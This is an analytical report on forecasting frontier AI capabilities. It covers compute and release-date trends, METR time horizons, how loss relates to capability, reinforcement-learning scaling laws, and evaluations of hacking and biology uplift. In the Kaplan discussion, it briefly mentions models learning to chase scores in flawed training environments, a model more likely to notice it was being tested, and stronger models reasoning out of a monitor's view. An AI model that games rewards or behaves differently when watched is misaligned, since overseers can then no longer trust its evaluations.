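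Their checks were also easier than forecasting a frontier model. They compared neighbouring periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they never extended a curve to a larger model than it had been fitted to. A separate check on 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026 was a harder test of whether the limits last over time, and the old limits mostly held outside mathematics. Still, the limits are set so that one model in 50 exceeds them, and a leading developer with unusually good post-training has more reason than most to expect its model to do so.

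### Forecasting agents by release date

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't use most of these methods, but release dates are always public. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that predict benchmark scores from either compute or release date. Some predict the score directly, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into the score. These measures include the general factor that Ruan and colleagues had used and the Elo rating, which comes from votes by people who compare two models' answers.

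The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. In a backtest, the forecaster fits a method to the data available at an earlier date and compares its forecast with what happened next. The researchers chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. They used it to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), Cybench (hacking) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research).

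Pimpale and colleagues forecast that, at the start of 2026, a general-purpose agent with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and a state-of-the-art agent would score 87%. In a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter put the best score at about 75% in August 2025. By that figure, the best agents were already about 21 points above the lower forecast but still about 12 points below the upper one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method didn't account for models that use more computation while answering.

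The 33-point gap between the two forecasts matters more for safety than an error of a few points in either. The gap comes from how hard people work to get the most out of a model, and an inability argument has to hold against people who work hard. A developer that planned around the 54% forecast would have underestimated what those people could get the model to do, even if 54% had been exactly right for a simple agent.

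### The length of tasks

The best-known forecast by date comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. Skilled people attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is therefore based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the model can work alone. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the model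 may not succeed half the time at each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The original trend, from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. In the new estimates, the doubling time depended heavily on the trend's start date. The right-hand column of this table extends each trend for a year from METR's estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

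| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |

All three lines fit real data, but their predictions differ by a factor of almost five after a year. Someone has to choose which line to extend, and experienced people have guessed both too high and too low.

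Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had already raised the January forecast somewhat to allow for the faster recent trend.

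By then the measurements had also become unreliable. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and every figure in the last column of the table exceeds that. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so METR had estimated the human time for the rest.

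Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems and finds hardly any difference between 2 minutes and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier increase in 2024, which may have made progress that year look faster than it was.

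Most of these problems affect the trend less than they affect the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated everything while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide every model's horizon by 2.3 without changing the slope of the trend. For a developer with a capability threshold at a fixed level of difficulty, an error that large could determine whether a model is safely below the threshold or over it.

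In November 2026, METR extended its set of tasks with much longer ones and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on some abilities is still exponential, but that models are weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. A trend in programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about an ability that depends on choosing what to try next, as some laboratory work does.

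### Did progress speed up?

A single benchmark rarely covers many years of models, because early models score near zero on it or later ones score near 100%. Capability indices get around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and built another for mathematics with this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

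Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 2 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88%. The fit uses all models and questions at once, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they weren't given the same tests.

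Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined these two indices, METR's time horizons, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tested eight types of curve on each, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit in hindsight, since a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly.

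Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of situation. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a change.

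A developer in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because the models that define it hadn't come out. The test is good at establishing that a break has happened, but it gives poor warning of the next one. It also leaves the current speed uncertain, because several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines.

There may have been another break since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate from an index of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide range around the 1.9, about 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October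 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The width of the range makes planning difficult. A level of ability that was 12 months away at the old pace is about six months away at 1.9 times that pace, and between four and nine months away across the whole range. A developer whose safeguards take eight months to prepare can't tell from this estimate whether it has a month to spare or is already four months late.

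### One model and the trend

Trends by date have another weakness for predicting a single planned model. They usually include only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier one, so they leave out disappointing models. The points therefore lie closer to the line than the results of actual training runs do, which makes a particular run look more predictable than it was. The points also come from different companies, so the trend may be an excellent guide to when some company will have a model with a 40-hour horizon but a poor one to whether this developer's next model will.

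The estimate for a single model can be far from the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was about five hours. On the long-run trend, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been about 6.5 hours, and on the fastest trend about 9, but METR estimated 12. Either the model was well above trend or the measurement was off, and the estimate's range of 5.3 to 66 hours is too wide to tell which.

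Compute-based methods come closer to describing a particular model, since they use its size or its family. But they assume that the new model gains about as much ability from its compute as related models did. Developers spend most of their research effort trying to get more ability from the same compute, which would make that assumption false.

A developer can find out how large such errors usually are by making the forecast for each of its past models, using only the data available before that training run, and recording how far off it was, much as Epoch AI did for its curves. The spread of those errors gives a more realistic range for the next model than the scatter around a fitted line. That range will be wide, because even a large developer has only a handful of past models to check.

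## How much do post-training and tools change what was forecast?

A scaling law for loss describes a model at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools come later, and users keep finding better prompts and writing better software around the model after release. Each of these can add capabilities that a forecast of the pretrained model leaves out.

### Same loss, different scores

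In December 2026, Kaplan published an article giving the losses of Anthropic's models and their scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table come from a detailed Chinese account of that article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
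|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
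| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models came out between June 2024 and February 2025. Someone who had perfectly forecast Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss would have expected no improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score was 10.5 points higher. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002.

A model with a lower loss can score worse than one with a higher loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower.

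Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so a comparison between the companies slightly favours Claude. This doesn't affect comparisons between OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's own index gives o1 about 143 and o3 about 147, close to Anthropic's figures.

Over longer periods, loss and ability do move together. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the November model, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.225 and the index rose by 46 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

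An inability argument has to establish an upper limit on what the model can do. A high predicted loss can't establish that limit, because post-training may add abilities that the pretrained model lacks. Predicted loss can still warn a developer, when it is low, that an inability argument will probably fail.

Forecasts from training compute have the same problem, and they can also miss gains from better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms now drive so much progress that total training compute reflects a model's ability much less well than loss does. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less.

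### What reinforcement learning builds on

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical reinforcement learning setup. The model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every solution is average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

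The result of reinforcement learning therefore depends on successes that may be too rare to show up in an ordinary test of the pretrained model. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.2%. Both models would look incapable on a test with one attempt per question, but reinforcement learning would have far more successes to reinforce in the first model.

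In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other tasks. Before this training, the model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts at BoxNet, a planning puzzle, and solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, the figures were 9.9% and 51%.

So a developer can learn something by sampling a pretrained model many times, but the model may be able to do more after training than those samples show. Reinforcement learning doesn't always expand the set of problems a model can solve, though. Cheng and colleagues more often found that the model did better after training when given one attempt and worse when given 1,024, especially in mathematics. The trained model tended to use fewer ways of solving each problem, and so lost some that had occasionally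 worked.

They also found that gains in the training subject didn't predict gains elsewhere. They trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and its scores on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction to Qwen's. A developer that plans to train its next model mainly on mathematics can't assume that the model's biology or hacking scores will rise in proportion or stay the same.

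### Elicitation as a source of error

Elicitation can change a score even when the model stays the same. The untrained Qwen model's result on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 34% only because the researchers let it try again. Retries help an attacker only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. That is often easy in hacking, where the attacker can see whether they got into the system, and much harder in a laboratory procedure that takes weeks.

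If past models were weakly elicited, a forecast based on them will underestimate what determined users can get from the new model, as the gap between Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts showed. Changing the test between models causes a less obvious error. Suppose a developer gives last year's model one attempt and this year's model ten, with better tools. Some of the rise in the score comes from the new test conditions, but a forecaster who extends the line treats the whole rise as progress in the model. Retesting the old models under the new conditions removes this error, though it can be expensive for agent tasks.

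In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed prompting, tools, fine-tuning and similar techniques. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. By their estimates, most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

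Those figures are out of date because they predate reasoning models. Expressing the gain from an elicitation technique as a multiple of training compute is still useful, because a forecaster can then include it in a scaling law. If they expect users to find a technique that helps as much as five times the training compute, they should read the forecast for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from the curve at 5 × 10^25. But each estimate applies to a particular benchmark, and forecasters can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques, because two of them may fix the same weakness.

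### Kaplan's objections and the replies

Kaplan published the data in answer to Pachocki, who had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. Two days before Kaplan's article came out, Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considered two of these objections in their own response to Pachocki's proposal.

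Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree about this gap, but say it makes the proposal to limit loss incomplete rather than harmful, since developers could add other limits later. They also think the gap may be very large, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a forecast based on loss could miss that increase in capability.

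Another objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding other training objectives. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so reporting a higher one doesn't hurt the developer. Making a model look weaker on a broad index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

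Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can still be extremely capable. They expect that auditors would notice such blatant tricks and that the standard could be improved over time. Auditors might read the training code, or train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They are less sure about honest changes, such as a new training objective, which may be hard to distinguish from gaming the measure. Gaming matters mostly to outsiders who rely on a company's reported loss, since a company has no reason to fool itself in a private forecast. But even an innocent change of objective can make the company's new losses impossible to compare with its earlier ones.

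Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic said flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

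Kaplan also cites scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same post-training process. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as pretraining strength increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

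Larsen and colleagues say that a limit on loss fails to cover post-training, while Kaplan says that it would encourage more post-training. The effect Kaplan describes is worse for forecasting. If developers respond to a limit by moving effort into reinforcement learning, more of each model's ability will come from a stage that a loss forecast doesn't cover, and the historical relation between loss and ability will predict ability less accurately.

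### How fast ability grows at a fixed loss

The Claude and GPT examples are striking pairs, and Kaplan chose them to make a point. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the average effect among models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula:

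index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the yearly gain between models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points per year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

Roughly half of the progress would therefore have happened even if pretraining had not improved. The gain of 6.9 points in a year is larger than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Ivanov also measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other texts, and the choice of text hardly changed the result. This slightly reduces the concern that OpenAI's loss series is misleading because its test text is all code.

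The estimate rests on only 19 models over 18 months. The formula explains 90% of the variation in their scores, but partly because it has so few points to fit. It uses release date as a proxy for everything that improved over the period, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning or better fine-tuning data. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to closed models, particularly if a limit on loss left post-training as the main way to improve them.

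Judging by the table, Ivanov's rate doesn't carry over well to closed models. At that rate, the Sonnet series would have gained 4.6 points in its eight months at constant loss, but it gained 10.5. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in less than a year, between GPT-4o and o3. Both periods include each company's first reasoning models, so the gains probably combine steady improvement with a large one-off jump that an average over 2025 and 2026 would not capture.

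A late-2026 forum post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The post suggests that each change happened when the company scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR, by contrast, attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research.

If nostalgebraist is right, each company has had one speed-up, which it could have foreseen because it knew when it was about to spend far more on reinforcement learning. If METR is right, the pace may keep increasing, and last year's gain at a fixed loss is too low an estimate for next year's. The data are too sparse to settle the disagreement, and both causes could be real.

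### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Developers would not have to guess so much if reinforcement learning had a scaling law of its own. Khatri and colleagues proposed one after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R0 is its starting rate. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

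A hypothetical model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with Cmid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 10,000, 56% after 50,000 and 58% after 100,000. Doubling compute from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds about 7 points, while doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 adds about 2.

Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first part of a run and predicting the rest. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run to predict the result at 100,000, and the first 16,000 of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run to predict the result at 45,000. The predictions closely matched the actual results.

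This is an advance, but the extrapolations covered only factors of two and 2.8, while OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a factor of at least 10,000. A curve that has begun to flatten is also easy to extend. In the invented example, a forecaster who assumed no change after 50,000 GPU-hours would be wrong by only two points.

The law assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose steadily, but the law doesn't predict how training on mathematics will affect virology. Cheng and colleagues tested similar laws on several subjects and found that the laws' reliability varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

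The ceiling also moves when the method changes. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer. Other methods looked better than their rivals when training used little compute, but worse when it used a lot. So a developer that fits a curve to last year's method may predict a ceiling that a seemingly minor engineering fix will raise.

The biggest obstacle to using the law before pretraining is that fitting it requires results from the start of the reinforcement-learning run, which can't begin until the pretrained model exists. A developer could borrow a curve from an older or smaller model, but it would probably be too low. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Khatri and colleagues' larger model matched and then surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. To predict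 the curve for a new model, the developer would have to run the same reinforcement learning on several pretrained models of different strength and learn how the curve's ceiling depends on pretraining loss.

Reinforcement-learning compute budgets are also changing quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A forecast that assumes the next budget will be like the last one can be wrong about compute by a factor of ten, even if its scaling law is correct.

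### Writing the assumption down

Every pre-training forecast of a released model includes an assumption about these later stages, stated or not. Converting a predicted loss into a score using existing models assumes that the next model will get the same post-training as those models. If the new model comes out eight months later, Ivanov's rate suggests adding 3 to 6 points for progress at a fixed loss, and the Sonnet series suggests adding more than 10. Adding nothing is inconsistent with both.

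METR, for example, stated such assumptions openly in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered, based on an aggressive extrapolation of its time-horizon trend over the next six months. It added that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend. It also disclosed that it had relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities and elicitation, which an outsider could not fully check.

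A developer can be more specific, because it controls its own training plans. For a hacking forecast, an invented set of assumptions might read:

- Reinforcement learning will use at most three times the compute of the previous model, with no new environments for finding or exploiting software flaws.
- Users will have a terminal, the best agent software available at release and up to 100 attempts per task.
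- The forecast covers the first six months after release and adds 3 to 11 index points for better methods at a fixed loss.
- The forecast lapses if the training plan changes, or if an early test after reinforcement learning begins falls outside the predicted range.

Someone needs to be responsible for the last entry. Pretraining and reinforcement learning often have separate teams, and the people who triple a reinforcement-learning budget in the fourth month may not know that a safety forecast depended on it. The developer could also give a separate forecast for each plausible budget. To use invented numbers, it might forecast a 5% chance of crossing a threshold with the planned reinforcement learning and a 25% chance with ten times as much. The company would then know, before approving the larger budget, that the decision could also change which safety argument it needs.

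## Can a forecast score be turned into a forecast of danger?

A developer that has stated all its assumptions about post-training still has only a forecast of test scores, whereas capability thresholds describe harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) hoped in *Frontier AI Regulation* that researchers might discover scaling laws that would predict dangerous capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and compute. Developers could then avoid training models with certain dangerous capabilities.

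To predict whether a planned model will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster has to know how general ability translates into a score on a dangerous-capability test, and how that score translates into harm. Suppose a developer gives its next model a 20% chance of a low score on a hacking test, a 50% chance of a middling one and a 30% chance of a high one. Suppose also that experts estimate the chance of being over the threshold at 2% for a model with a low score, 15% for a middling score and 60% for a high score. The overall chance that the model is over the threshold is 0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 26%.

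Now suppose the experts can't say whether a high score means a 30% or a 90% chance that the model is dangerous. The overall chance of danger is then anywhere from 17% to 35%, and a better forecast of the score won't narrow this range. If the developer knew that the model would get a high score, the range would widen to 30% to 90%.

The amount of harm a given score implies can also change while the model stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues argue that an ability is dangerous only if it makes harm much more likely than it would be without the model. If the instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Better defences can also make the same ability less dangerous.

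### Few laws for dangerous abilities

Three years later, most published scaling laws still cover ordinary benchmarks. Two partial exceptions are Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for hacking and machine-learning research, which rely on release dates, and a study by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, which included questions on virology and computer security.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes at the problem from the other side. It proposes a law for the effort needed to keep a given risk under control:

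B = a × N^α

B is the effort, N is the model's size, and a and α are constants that differ between risks. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In a preregistered case study on small text classifiers, the computation needed to defend a model to a fixed standard grew with an α of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much defensive computation (2.6 to 6 times across the interval).

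A law like this could help a developer budget for a safeguards argument if it held for filters on frontier models. It doesn't predict whether the model will be dangerous enough to need that argument.

The shortage is probably partly because these studies are expensive. Fitting a scaling law takes many models, and a serious test of hacking or biology can take days of expert work per model. A large developer could fit a scaling law privately to its own past models, and might prefer not to publish which training choices make a model better at hacking.

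### Hacking skill without the hacking data

The first ingredient Anderljung and colleagues listed was training data, and Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has measured how training data affects hacking ability. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

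Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before the release but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that material, using an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on.

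*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores. The right-hand column shows them as odds.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro as released, after the removal | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |

The extra training had raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Percentage points understate the effect near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise. On a log-odds scale, which turns an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% into a straight line, the removal reversed 27% of the gain.

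If removing the data always lowered the log-odds of solving a task by the same amount, a model that would otherwise solve 50% of the tasks would solve 31%, but one that would otherwise solve 97% would solve 94%. The filter would make less difference on this test as models improved. Moonshot published one pair of models, so outsiders can't check whether the effect is constant. A developer that wanted to include data in a scaling law would need such pairs at several sizes.

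The high remaining score suggests that most of the hacking skill came from general training in coding and agent work, although the filter may also have missed some security material. If the skill is mostly general, a forecaster should be able to learn a good deal about it from forecasts of ordinary ability. But the choice of benchmark matters. According to Kimi, the company's product site, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. A forecaster who correctly predicted that five-point rise would have had little reason to expect the hacking score to more than double.

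The relation between a model's general test scores and its dangerous capabilities can change quickly, as it did with Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was comparable to Anthropic's larger Fable 5 on many tests but weaker at hacking and biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. In early September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 showed Opus 5.5 equalling or exceeding Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test it reported. A forecaster who had used Opus 5 to estimate how much the Opus family lags in hacking would have underestimated Opus 5.5.

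In biology, a newer and generally stronger model can even do worse. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a trial that counted critical failures in virology protocols. Protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, even though METR's time horizon estimate more than doubled between those two models. The average then fell to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, when a trend through the first two results would have predicted a rise.

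### From written answers to a laboratory

Mythos Preview also scored 0.81 and 0.94 on long written virology tasks, but nobody in the protocol trial produced a complete protocol with its help. Even a complete protocol would not show that its writer could carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

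The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

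The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks out of five: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, compared with four in the group with language models (5.2%).

This result was surprisingly poor because Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their high scores on written tests of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning. Leading models already outperformed experts on such tests. A forecaster who had used those scores to predict what a novice could achieve would have been badly wrong.

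But the trial had too few successes to rule out an important effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the top of the interval, a 6.6% success rate without models would rise to about 17% with them, which many people would call meaningful help.

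Other measures favoured the models slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the success rate with models was typically 1.4 times the rate without them, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

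When success is rare, small gains at each step barely change the number of people who finish, as in the ten-step attack. A forecaster would therefore learn more by repeating the trial with newer models and tracking progress at each step than by waiting for the completion rate to change.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between written test results and laboratory results. Written tests may leave out skills that people learn by watching and doing, which would explain why both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used the models poorly. When choosing DNA pieces, for example, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, which a beginner may not notice. Two in five people in the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

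If tests leave out physical skill, a high score will keep overstating the danger until models or their tools can teach that skill. If the score overstates the danger mainly because people use the model poorly, the danger could grow as they get more practice, even if the model doesn't change. A developer can't tell from the score alone which is the case.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An expert can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question, so a model with the same score may be more dangerous in expert hands. Hong and colleagues also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as buying materials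 and setting up a laboratory. They tested the skills separately and did not ask anyone to carry out a complete project.

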